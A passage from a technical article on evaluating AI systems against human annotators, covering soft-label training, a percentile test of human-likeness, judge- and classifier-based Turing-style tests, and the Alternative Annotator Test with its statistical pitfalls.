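Smoothing moved the predictions closer to people's answers on average, but it didn't help the model identify contested items. Very heavy smoothing did slightly better than soft labels on the most divided third of the items, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167. On the least divided third, its predictions were more than twice as far from people's answers as those from soft labels. The small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

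Kohli also repeated the experiment with 80 annotators for training and the other 20 for testing. Training on soft labels still worked better, with a KL divergence of 0.171 compared with 0.212 for the best smoothed model. Both figures are higher than before, by about as much as we would expect when measuring against 20 people instead of 100.

Soft-label training does not need a large panel for every item. In Kohli's experiments, three annotators per item gave 81% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 annotators gave, but only 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation. With 20 annotators, the figures were 94% and 89%.

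Other studies also find that soft labels mainly improve the predicted distribution. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on language inference, politeness and image recognition. Soft labels reduced KL divergence by 13% to 32%. They raised accuracy on inference from 51.8% to 55.3% and hardly changed it on the other two tasks. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that soft labels improved the match to annotators' uncertainty without necessarily improving the classification score.

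Training doesn't require the shares of each answer. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on one human vote per picture, randomly redrawn on each pass through the data. On average, this affects the model in the same way as soft labels, because each answer is drawn in proportion to how often people gave it. With about 50 votes available per picture, the two methods did equally well, with a cross-entropy of 0.505 for single votes and 0.510 for soft labels, against 0.728 for majority labels. With five votes per picture, single votes did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586), though this comparison rests on only five training runs for each method.

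Soft labels can also appear to raise accuracy only because collecting more annotations corrects mistakes in the original labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) controlled for this by having 480 people re-annotate images of handwritten digits, then training some models on the new majority labels and others on soft labels from the same annotations. On images that people had disagreed about, one small network scored 69.8% with majority labels and 73.7% with soft labels, so some of the gain comes from the soft labels themselves.

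The study also included a set of ambiguous digits whose soft labels came from a model instead of people. When people re-annotated these images, the most common label changed on about a third of them. Networks trained on the model's labels learned them easily, but the networks' uncertainty did not follow that of the human annotators.

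## Test whether the answers could have come from a person

If a system gives only one answer per item, an evaluator can't compare the spread of its answers with the spread of human answers, but can still test whether a person could have given the whole set. One method is to calculate how probable the answers would be if a person had given them. Another is to show the answers to judges and see whether they can tell if a person or the system gave them.

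### The percentile test

Liu and Okatani's test is for pairwise rankings, in which an annotator picks one of a pair, such as two photographs. It starts from the share of the pool that prefers the more popular answer to each pair. A person's answer then behaves like the toss of a biased coin (a *Bernoulli* variable) whose bias is the share for that pair. If a person's answers to different pairs are independent, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the separate probabilities. For example, if the shares for three pairs are 80%, 70% and 60%, the probability of siding with the majority on the first two and with the minority on the third is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224.

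The test lists every possible sequence, from most to least probable, and adds up the probabilities down the list:

| Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Probability | Running total (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority | majority | majority | 0.336 | 33.6% |
| majority | majority | minority | 0.224 | 56.0% |
| majority | minority | majority | 0.144 | 70.4% |
| majority | minority | minority | 0.096 | 80.0% |
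| minority | majority | majority | 0.084 | 88.4% |
| minority | majority | minority | 0.056 | 94.0% |
| minority | minority | majority | 0.036 | 97.6% |
| minority | minority | minority | 0.024 | 100% |

The running total at the system's own sequence is its *percentile*, Q. In their experiment, Liu and Okatani call a system distinguishable from humans if Q is 90% or more. A person could produce any of these sequences, so the test needs a cut-off. At 90%, a person would fail about one time in ten.

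Statisticians usually analyse paired comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength and is good for ranking a fixed set, such as the teams in a league. Liu and Okatani instead give each pair its own share, because they want to evaluate the system rather than rank the photographs.

No computer could list all the sequences for 300 pairs, since there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. But many are equally probable, so the program can sort them in blocks. Suppose the majority share is 60% on 100 of the pairs, 80% on another 100 and 95% on the rest. The probability of a sequence then depends only on how many majority answers it contains in each group. Each count ranges from 0 to 100, so there are 101³ combinations, or about a million. In a group of n pairs with share θ, a sequence with k majority answers has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the number of such sequences is the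 number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. The program sorts the combinations by the probability of a single sequence in each, then adds up the probabilities one block at a time.

### Unanimous panels

Estimating a pair's share as the fraction of the panel that chose each answer fails when the panel is unanimous. The answer nobody chose then has an estimated probability of zero, and so does every sequence that contains it. If the system gives even one such answer, Q is 100%, whatever it answered on the other 299 pairs.

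Real people would fail in the same way. If 90% of the pool prefers one object, a panel of five will all choose it 59% of the time. Over 50 such pairs where the panel was unanimous, a careful person has a 99.5% chance of giving at least one minority answer.

Liu and Okatani therefore ask for confidence ratings on unanimous pairs. They assume that people who are "very confident" would always give the same answer again, that "somewhat confident" people would do so 75% of the time, and that people who are "not confident" would do so 50% of the time. If q₀, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the three ratings, from least to most confident, the share is

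θ = ½q₀ + ¾q₁ + q₂

The estimate is the value of θ that makes the unanimous choices and the ratings together most probable. For n people, of whom n₀, n₁ and n₂ gave the three ratings, it maximises θⁿ × q₀ⁿ⁰ × q₁ⁿ¹ × q₂ⁿ². Suppose ten people choose the same object, and two are not confident, four somewhat confident and four very confident. Averaging their confidence would give 0.80, and their agreement raises the estimate to 0.84. A minority answer on this pair now makes the system's sequence about five times less probable than a majority answer would, rather than impossible.

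The repair doesn't help if all ten people are very confident, because the estimate then returns to 100%. Confidence also shows how firmly people hold their own answers, not how many others would agree. Viewers of The Dress can be quite certain of its colours and still contradict each other. A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary vote to each side, so that ten votes out of ten become 11 out of 12, or 92%.

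### Thirteen material attributes

Liu and Okatani tried the test on photographs of materials. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, compared pairs of photographs on thirteen attributes, such as hardness, glossiness and beauty. Each attribute had 1,000 pairs for training and 300 for testing. Five people judged each pair, and when all five agreed on a test pair, ten more judged it and rated their confidence.

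The researchers trained the same image-recognition network in four ways. Three versions learned the majority labels and differed in how training penalised errors. The fourth, RankDist, learned the share of people who chose each photograph. These are the values of Q, in per cent, for eight of the attributes:

| Attribute | RankCNN (squared error) | RankNet (hinge loss) | RankNet (cross-entropy) | RankDist |
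|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Fragile | 99.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 89.1 |
| Transparent | 100 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Glossy | 72.4 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 32.9 |
| Beautiful | 39.8 | 38.9 | 32.3 | 38.3 |
| Aged | 0.7 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Cold | 1.8 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 0.2 |
| Wet | 25.3 | 27.2 | 7.9 | 0.3 |

The four versions were distinguishable from humans on 3, 2, 3 and 1 of the thirteen attributes respectively. These counts are limited evidence, because a person who took the test thirteen times would fail it 1.3 times on average. RankDist's single failure is therefore no more than we would expect from a person. The evidence against the other three versions is that some of their values are at or near 100%.

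RankCNN scored 100% on transparency, while the other three versions scored 10% or less. A few answers that contradicted nearly unanimous panels could produce a gap that large, so an evaluator should check which answers caused it before concluding that RankCNN misjudges transparency in general. The researchers dropped test pairs if anyone on the first panel could not decide between the photographs. The results therefore apply to fairly clear comparisons, and the networks might have done better or worse on ambiguous ones.

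### A system can pass by being too typical

Liu and Okatani describe Q as a measure of how close a system comes to the most probable human answers. But the most probable sequence of answers is not a typical one. Their paper does not include the example below or the criticism based on it.

Suppose there are 100 pairs and 70% of the pool prefers the more popular answer on each. Q is then simply the probability that a person would give at least as many majority answers as the system did:

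| Majority answers out of 100 | Q | Result at the 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 0% | passes |
| 78 | 4.8% | passes |
| 70 | 54.9% | passes |
| 65 | 88.4% | passes |
| 64 | 92.0% | fails |
| 50 | almost 100% | fails |

A typical person gives the majority answer to about 70 of the 100 questions. A system that gives it to all 100 gets the best possible score, even though a person would have about a 3 in 10¹⁶ chance of doing so. The test is one-sided because it rejects systems that agree with the majority too rarely but never those that agree too often. A pass shows only that the system's answers are not unusually eccentric, so a system can pass without answering like a person.

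An evaluator can correct this by requiring Q to be between 5% and 95%. In the example, systems with 63 to 77 majority answers would then pass. In the published results, this two-sided rule gives 5 failures for RankCNN, 3 for each version of RankNet and 5 for RankDist. RankDist goes from having the fewest failures to tying for the most, because it agreed with the majority too often on five attributes (aged, cold, light, resilient and wet). This is probably because it learned what share of people gave each answer but then always gave the one it predicted was more popular. If it had picked answers at random in proportion to the predicted shares, it might have passed.

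A study of chatbots also shows that a system can pass as human while varying too little. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, asked whether chatbots behave like people. According to the Santa Fe Institute's news brief on the study, *A test of AI personalities and behavior*, OpenAI's GPT-3 was detectably non-human, while its successor GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from humans. But Wadley, in a University of Michigan article on the same work, reports that the chatbot's personality and preferences were much narrower than the human range. Both findings can be true because a chatbot can pass for one person without showing the variety found across a population.

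### People's answers are not independent

The percentile test assumes that a person's answer to one pair does not help predict their answer to the next. This is doubtful if some people agree with the common view of glossiness much more often than others do.

Suppose half the pool gives the majority answer 80% of the time and the other half gives it 60% of the time. The majority share is still 70% on every pair, so the test still requires at least 65 majority answers out of 100. Nearly everyone in the first half passes, but 82% of the second half fail. The test is supposed to reject about one in ten real people, but it would reject about 41% of them.

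Small panels make matters worse on contested pairs. With a pool split 60 to 40, as in the earlier example, members of a five-person panel side with its majority about 70% of the time on average, but people outside the panel do so only about 54% of the time. If the evaluator used the panel's shares without adjusting them, almost everybody would fail a test of 100 such pairs.

To check for both problems, the evaluator can ask a few dozen new people to judge all the pairs and calculate Q for each person. If the model is sound, their values will be spread fairly evenly between 0% and 100%, with about one in ten above 90%. If far more are above 90%, the evaluator should compare the system's Q with these people's values rather than with the fixed threshold. Liu and Okatani do not report such a check.

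The test also doesn't account for which pairs get the minority answers. When all pairs have the same share, 30 minority answers scattered at random give the same Q as 30 concentrated on pairs that show metal objects. A judge who could see the answers beside the photographs might notice the difference.

### Ask judges who gave the answer

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether a machine or a person is replying. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, extended the idea to six language and vision tasks. They collected answers from 549 people and 26 AI models, then ran 25,650 trials with 1,126 human judges. The judge typically saw one answer and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine. Half the answers came from people. In the conversation task, judges read a dialogue and classified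 both speakers.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to do the same job. Most were support vector machines, which look for a boundary that separates two groups of data points. In the table, accuracy is the average of the success rates on human and AI answers, so guessing scores 50%:

| Task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged human | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of classifier |
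|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 67% | 54% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 53% | 53% | higher than people |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 57% | 66% |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 39% | 58% | lower than people |
| Naming three objects in a picture | 53% | 37% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

Human judges did only slightly better than guessing. The classifiers did much better on every task except colour, even though the one for picture descriptions was not given the pictures and the one for conversation got only one sentence at a time. The comparison favours the classifiers, because they were trained on labelled examples and the judges had no training.

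The third column has to be read alongside the second. Judges took 67% of human picture descriptions to be human but only 54% of AI ones, a gap of 13 percentage points. Without the human figure, the 54% could be misread as showing that judges could not tell the difference.

A system can also score higher than people. When two copies of the chatbot BlenderBot talked to each other, judges called them human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for two people talking to each other. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) describes a test by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5, playing a suitable character, to be human more often than they did the real person. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that the logic of the test implies a machine should never outperform humans and that its ideal score is 50%. A judge who reliably picks the machine as the human can still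 tell the two apart, despite labelling them wrongly. Judge-based tests therefore need an equivalence margin on both sides of the human result.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system's ability to pass for human is only weakly related to its scores on standard performance measures. They compared five systems that describe pictures, using standard scores for how closely each system's wording matched descriptions written by people. GIT had a better standard score than BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Five systems are enough to show that the two rankings can differ, but too few to estimate how closely they are related on other tasks.

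### What the judges can see and ask

The same researchers also ran a live test, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo by phone and then decided which was which. Judges were right in all ten conversations. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, but it is much higher than the 57% for judges who read finished conversations. The judges in the live test could ask personal questions and compare the two sets of replies. The length and speed of the replies may also have helped them identify the AI.

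*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* makes a similar objection to brief, restricted chats, in which subtler weaknesses have little chance to appear. The same objection applies to restricted tests of perceptual judgement. A judge who can choose the photographs can pick pairs on which nearly all people agree, and a single odd answer may then be enough to expose the system.

Researchers can also make a system look more human by removing its worst answers. Zhang and colleagues regenerated conversations between two copies of GPT-3 when the models began repeating themselves, and acknowledged that this favoured the machines. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI systems that hold spoken conversations, and left out dialogues in which the system revealed what it was. This is reasonable for studying voice and manner, but an evaluator who wants to know how a system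 will come across in use should keep every answer.

Some judges are also better than others at telling AI from people. In the speech study, the participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and the least familiar 64.2%. Gender and education made little difference. A system that passes with judges unfamiliar with AI may therefore fail with more experienced ones, or with the same judges a year later.

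### Control conditions

When judges do no better than chance, the evaluator needs to know whether they could have noticed a difference. For this reason, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) included controls in their test in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*. Their system, AdaptiveNN, examines a picture one small region at a time, somewhat as the eye does. They showed 39 judges pairs of examples, supposedly one from a person and one from a machine, and asked them to identify the machine's. Some examples showed where the viewer had looked, and others showed how difficult the viewer found each picture. Each judge completed 216 trials.

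Without telling the judges, the researchers replaced the machine's behaviour in some trials with that of another person, and in others with random behaviour:

| Pair | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|
| AdaptiveNN and a person | 50–51% |
| Two people | 49–50% |
| Random behaviour and a person | at least 80% |

The trials with two people test the set-up. Neither person is the machine, so the expected accuracy is 50% however good the judges are. If accuracy were well above that, the presentation must have given away which example was in the machine's place. The trials with random behaviour show that the judges were paying attention and understood the task.

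But random behaviour is easy to spot, and judges who notice it might still miss a system that is slightly too regular. A more demanding control would differ from human behaviour by a known, modest amount, such as by always looking where most people look. AdaptiveNN may be too regular in this way. In a separate comparison, the regions it selected matched the combined gaze of about 60 viewers at least as well as a single viewer's gaze did.

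The researchers report that accuracy on AdaptiveNN did not differ significantly from 50%, which by itself is weak evidence of equivalence. Their figures are stronger evidence because, even for the test with the larger deviation from 50%, they imply a 95% confidence interval that stays below 55%. The system would therefore also have passed an equivalence test with a margin of five points.

Controls are just as important when judges see one example at a time. In the speech study, judges took real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, compared with 7% to 31% for the AI systems. All nine systems fall short of both the human rate and the 50% that Li, Gao and colleagues treat as the pass mark. The human rate is a better standard, because a system could reach 55% and still be 32 points below real people in English and 15 points below in Chinese.

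The speech study also used synthetic voices to read out scripts, some adapted from human conversations and some written by GPT-4o. Judges took these recordings for human about 36% of the time, compared with about 16% for the AI systems. Even the scripts adapted from human conversations did not pass as human when read in a synthetic voice, so the voice was part of the problem. The AI systems' lower score suggests that the way they conversed also gave them away. Controls like this, which change one feature at a time, help to explain why a system fails as well as detect that it does.

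### More answers make a system easier to detect

A judge who sees one answer has little to go on. Take the 100 pairs with a 70% majority, and a system that always gives the majority answer. A judge who knows which answer is more popular should say "person" on seeing a minority answer and "system" otherwise. This identifies the system every time but recognises a person only 30% of the time, so the judge's accuracy is 65%. Given n answers from the same source, the judge should say "system" only if all of them are majority answers, and is then right with probability

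1 − 0.7ⁿ ÷ 2

The judge's accuracy is 92% with five answers and 99% with ten. It would stay at 50% for a system that picks answers in the same proportions as people do, however many answers the judge saw, as long as people's answers are independent.

In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with real judgements. They trained classifiers to tell language models' ratings from people's, using only the scores and the texts that received them. Each classifier estimates how likely a single judgement is to have come from a model, then combines these estimates across a group of judgements from the same source. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of AI judgements that the classifier identifies with the share of judgements it labels as AI that are in fact AI. Random guessing scores about 50%.

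On preferences between chatbot replies, F1 rose from 63.9% with one judgement to 85.0% with sixteen. F1 also depended on how much information each judgement contained. For reviews of scientific papers, F1 was 97.2% when the classifier saw all five of a reviewer's scores and 72.3% when it saw only one. F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7% when the researchers merged the three degrees of preference for each chatbot reply into one.

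If a system will label thousands of items, passing the test on single yes-or-no answers is weak evidence that its judgements can't be told from human ones. The evaluator should give the judge or classifier large batches of answers, each batch from one source, on their original scale.

The classifiers also relied on patterns specific to particular models. On ratings of chatbot replies, F1 was 99.8% when the AI judgements came from one model, but 66.9% when they came from a mixture of ten. If a classifier could not tell the mixture's ratings from human ones, that would not show that any of the ten models rates as people do.

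### When a classifier detects what people cannot

If a classifier beats chance on answers that were not in its training data, the system's answers differ from the human ones in some way. The evaluator then has to find out how they differ and whether the difference matters.

A classifier's success may come from how the answers were collected. Zhang and colleagues told people to write at least six words about each picture and not to begin with "There is", among other rules that did not apply to the AI models. A classifier might learn to recognise the effects of such rules. The researchers found no clear pattern in sentence length, punctuation or word frequency, so simple differences of this kind are unlikely to explain the result. When tested on a model left out of training, their classifiers still beat people at identifying AI answers in picture descriptions and word association. They did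 slightly worse than people on conversation, which suggests that some of what they had learned was specific to certain chatbots.

The difference may also be no larger than the differences between people. Suppose the average person calls 50% of a set of remarks toxic and the system calls 60% toxic. With enough answers, a classifier could easily distinguish the system from an average person. But if people's rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, about one person in six is at least as strict as the system. For a fair comparison, the evaluator can train the same classifier to pick out one person from the rest of the pool, and repeat this for many people. If it identifies individuals as accurately as it identifies the system, the system is no more unusual than they are. The comparison requires many answers from each person and a record of who gave them.

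A difference that nobody notices in a single answer can still matter when many answers are added up. The features that Li, Tan and colleagues found most useful for detection suggest that language models rate complex or confident texts more highly than people do. Each rating may look human, but a developer who used thousands of them to choose between two chatbots might pick the more long-winded one.

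Some detectable differences are harmless, however. If people misclick on 2% of items and the system never does, a classifier may be able to use this difference to identify the system, but most evaluators would welcome fewer misclicks. An evaluator who cares only whether users find the answers natural can rely on human judges, provided the judges are as experienced as the users and see as many answers.

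A classifier may fail to find a difference because it is a poor classifier. In the speech study, nine general-purpose AI models averaged 45% accuracy at telling human from machine speech, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. About two-thirds of the dialogues were artificial, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%. People scored 73%. Li, Gao and colleagues then trained one of the nine models to rate dialogues on 18 features, such as rhythm, emotion and excessive agreement, and to base its verdict on those ratings. Its accuracy on the same dialogues rose from 42% to 96%. An evaluator who had used only the original model might have concluded that the speech systems sounded human.

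## Test whether the system does as well as an annotator held out of the panel

A system can do as well as an additional human annotator even if its answers would not pass for human. To test this weaker claim, the evaluator can take one person out of the panel and check whether that person or the system comes closer to the remaining members. Calderon and colleagues presented such a procedure, the *Alternative Annotator Test*, at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It requires at least three people who have judged many of the same items, and it gives a yes-or-no result.

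### The steps of the test

The evaluator first scores the held-out person and the system on each item by their agreement with the other annotators who judged it. If the answers are categories, the score is

score = number of others who gave the same answer ÷ number of others

Suppose the other three annotators labelled a remark "toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic". If the held-out annotator labelled it "not toxic" and the system labelled it "toxic", the annotator scores 1/3 and the system 2/3.

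If the answers are numbers, the score of an answer x is

score = −√(average of (x − h)² over the others' ratings h)

The minus sign makes higher scores better. The answer nearer to the others' average rating always gets the higher score. For free text, the score is the average similarity between the answer and what the others wrote.

On each item, the system scores higher, the person scores higher, or they tie. Let ρ(system) be the share of items on which the system does at least as well as the person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person does at least as well as the system. Ties count towards both. The null hypothesis is

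ρ(system) ≤ ρ(person) − ε

where ε is the allowance for the system's lower cost. To test it, the evaluator sets d to 1 on items where the person scores higher, −1 where the system does and 0 where they tie. If d has mean d̄ and standard deviation s over n items, the paired t-test uses

t = (d̄ − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

The system wins against this person if t is far enough below zero. (With fewer than 30 items, the t-test is unreliable, and Calderon and colleagues recommend a test based on ranks.)

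The evaluator then puts this person back, holds out the next, and so on through the panel. With several tests, some wins may be due to luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction limits the expected share of false wins among all the wins. It also remains valid when the tests depend on one another, as these do, because each person helps to set the standard for the rest. For m annotators, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

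(i ÷ m) × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

With three annotators, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The evaluator finds the last p-value within its limit, and counts that test and all those before it as wins. P-values of 0.006, 0.015 and 0.20 give two wins. If the second were 0.03, there would be only one, even though 0.03 is below the usual 0.05.

The *winning rate* is the share of annotators the system wins against. The system passes if the winning rate is at least one half, so with three annotators it has to beat two.

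The winning rate is a poor way to choose between two systems, because with three annotators it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Calderon and colleagues instead compare systems by their *average advantage probability*, which is ρ(system) averaged over all the annotators. It doesn't depend on the allowance, and collecting more items makes it more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

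### What the allowance does

For example, one annotator's test might have 100 items, with the system scoring higher on 20, the person scoring higher on 15, and the two tying on 65. Then ρ(system) is 0.85, ρ(person) is 0.80, and d̄ is −0.05. The standard deviation is 0.592, which gives a standard error of 0.059.

With an allowance of 0.1, t = (−0.05 − 0.1) ÷ 0.059, or about −2.5. The p-value is 0.006, so the system wins. With no allowance, t is about −0.84 and the p-value is 0.20, so the system does not win.

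The two calculations use the same data but test different claims. Without an allowance, the system must be shown to be better than the person, and 100 items are too few to establish a lead of five points. If all three members of a panel gave results like these, establishing that lead would take more than 500 items. A system exactly as good as the person would nearly always fail, however many items the evaluator collected. With an allowance, the test becomes one of non-inferiority, which a somewhat worse system can pass. Suppose the person had scored higher on 20 items and the system on 15. With an allowance of 0.2, t would again be about −2.5, and the system would win even though it did worse.

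Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The allowance rises with expertise because replacing an expert saves more money, and because experts are usually more reliable and so harder for the system to match. But mistakes also tend to do more harm on tasks that need experts. The researchers say an evaluator may consider how serious mistakes would be, yet their rule of thumb makes the test most lenient on the tasks where this harm may be greatest. An evaluator who uses 0.2 should be able to say why losing to an expert on up to 20 more items in every hundred would be acceptable.

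The recommended values also rest partly on where the results changed. When the researchers tried different allowances on four models, nearly everything failed below 0.05 and nearly everything passed above 0.3. The allowance can therefore decide the outcome, but these results don't establish how large a loss is tolerable. Reporting the winning rate for a range of allowances would let readers apply their own standard.

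The categories are open to interpretation, and two later papers set different allowances for similar annotators. Each used three graduate students to check a language model that scores other models' answers. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) set the allowance at 0.1 because the task needed little expertise. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) treated the students as skilled annotators and used 0.15.

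### Ties can carry a poor system through

The earlier made-up task, with a pool split 60 to 40 on every item, shows how often ties occur. Suppose the panel has three people. When the two who remain disagree with each other, any answer matches exactly one of them, so the system and the held-out person tie. These are the expected results for each respondent:

| Respondent | Scores higher than the held-out person | Scores lower | Ties | Does at least as well |
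|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answering | 14.4% | 6.4% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Sampler | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Coin flip | 12.0% | 14.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% |
| Contrarian | 9.6% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 78.4% |
| Another person from the pool | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The last column shows the advantage probability. Calderon and colleagues value it for being easy to interpret, but it can be misread, because a system can get a seemingly good score and still do worse than another person would. The contrarian, which always gives the minority answer, does at least as well as a person on 78% of items, while another person would do so on 87.5%. The evaluator should calculate the same figure for people, for example by comparing pairs of annotators on their agreement with the rest.

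With enough items, the coin flip would pass even under the smallest recommended allowance. The contrarian would fail under the allowance for crowd workers but pass under the one for skilled annotators or experts.

Calderon and colleagues warn about this. They ask evaluators to report how well the annotators agree, and to use an allowance below 0.1 and more items if agreement is low. They also acknowledge that the procedure can't fully prevent someone from deliberately recruiting weak annotators to make the test easier.

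Ties are also common when one answer dominates. In SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries, three experts rated each summary's factual consistency from 1 to 5, and 89% of their ratings were 5. The language model Mistral-7B gave a 5 to 97% of the summaries. It beat all three experts, although its ratings correlated only 0.10 with theirs. GPT-4o's ratings correlated 0.62 with the experts', but it gave a 5 only 34% of the time and beat none of the experts. Calderon and colleagues concede that a system that always answered 5 would pass.

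Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. Suppose the other annotators' majority is 5 on 89 items and 4 on 11, and the held-out person always sides with it. A system that always says 5 ties with that person on 89 items and loses on 11. With an allowance of 0.2, it still passes the comparison (t is about −2.9). After weighting, the 11 items count for as much as the other 89 together, so the system's shortfall rises from 0.11 to 0.50 and it fails. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because these 100 weighted items carry only about as much information as 39 unweighted ones.

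Having many categories can also cause ties. If annotators rarely agree, the held-out annotator and the system may both match nobody and tie at zero. In the researchers' simulations, adding categories made the test harder to pass when annotators were reliable and easier when they were not. The researchers recommend also reporting accuracy against the majority label.

### The best possible system never dissents

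The theorem mentioned earlier shows that a system does best on this test by giving the panel's majority answer or its average, which earns a perfect advantage probability of 1. The proof for categories counts the held-out person's vote towards the majority. If that person voted with the majority, they tie with the system. If not, the majority answer had at least as many votes as theirs. Holding the person out removes one vote from their answer and none from the majority's, so the system scores higher. The system therefore never does worse than anyone on the panel.

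The average has the same advantage when the answers are numbers. Suppose three people rate an item 1, 1 and 5, and the system gives their average, 2.33. When we hold out the person who said 5, the other two average 1, so the system is off by 1.33 and the person is off by 4. When we hold out someone who said 1, the other two average 3, so the system is off by 0.67 and the person is off by 2. The system does better than all three people, although none of them gave its rating and it may not describe anyone's opinion.

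So the test favours modal answering over answering as people do. In the table, the sampler only draws level with the held-out person, while modal answering comes out ahead. A pass therefore can't support either of the stronger claims, that the system's answers look like a person's or that they reproduce the spread of opinion. (The researchers also suggest ways to give minority opinions more weight.)

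No real system should be expected to reach 1, because that would require information about how this particular panel voted, and a system can at best learn how the pool votes. In the made-up task, a system that always gives the pool's majority answer scores 0.936. On a fine numerical scale, the ceiling can be much lower. Suppose three experts' marks are independent and normally distributed around the right mark. A system that always gave the right mark would be closer than the held-out expert to the average of the other two only about 70% of the time. An advantage probability of 0.7 may therefore be excellent on one task and worse than the contrarian's on another.

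### Results on ten datasets in early 2025

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six language models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tried four prompting techniques on some of the datasets: a plain request, a request with four worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and a vote among several models or prompts. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. The table shows seven of them, with the model that had the highest advantage probability when given a plain request:

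| Task | Annotators | Allowance | Best model | Advantage probability | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Framing of climate news | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | GPT-4o | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 undergraduates | 0.15 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Quality of emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.75 |
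| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0 |
| Relation between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Describing an abstract shape | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o had the same advantage probability on emotional support and MT-Bench, but it passed the test on emotional support and didn't beat any annotator on MT-Bench. This may be partly because MT-Bench had less data. Each annotator had judged about 640 items on emotional support but only 82 on MT-Bench, where most items had just two annotators. A failure on so few items is weak evidence that the system is worse than a person.

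On word relations, two people chose the same one of the 16 relations only 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on this task although it matched the majority label only 39% of the time, an accuracy that would usually rule a system out.

When annotators answer several questions about each item, an evaluator should test each question separately, because a single verdict for the whole dataset can be misleading. On skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six students overall. It also beat all six on colours and bluish glow, but only one on asymmetry and none on border irregularity. Since the annotators were students, even passing on every question would only show that the model could replace a student, not a dermatologist.

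Worked examples in the prompt helped most models. On SummEval, no model passed with a plain request, but two did after seeing four examples, partly because the examples led them to use the scale more like the experts did. Step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases.

Most of the successful models needed fewer than 100 items to pass with an allowance of 0.2, and typically 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. The larger allowance requires fewer items partly because it holds the system to a lower standard.

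### Later uses and criticisms

The most demanding of these later uses is in *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions on which a combination of language models grades the answers. *LEXam* compared this grader with three legal experts on 50 answers, with the allowance set to zero, and the grader won against all three. Since the calculation allowed no ties, the grader must have been nearer than each expert to the average of the other two on at least 32 of the 50 answers. By the bell-curve calculation above, a grader that always gave the right mark would be nearer on about 35. This is strong evidence that the grader matches the experts' shared standard better than one of them would alone, though three experts are a small sample of examiners.

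Other papers conclude more from a pass than it supports. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, the model beat two of three students on 120 questions, and the paper concludes that the model's judgments can be relied on with confidence. The result shows that the model can take the place of a student, but not that the students were reliable, so papers should report the annotators' agreement with each other alongside the winning rate.

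The test works badly when many people each judge a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each. With ten items, the standard error in the worked example would be 0.19 instead of 0.06, and correcting for 288 tests makes each one even harder to pass. *STATe-of-Thoughts* found the winning rate uninformative and used the advantage probability instead. The advantage probability is a sensible way to rank systems, but it doesn't show whether any of them can replace a person.

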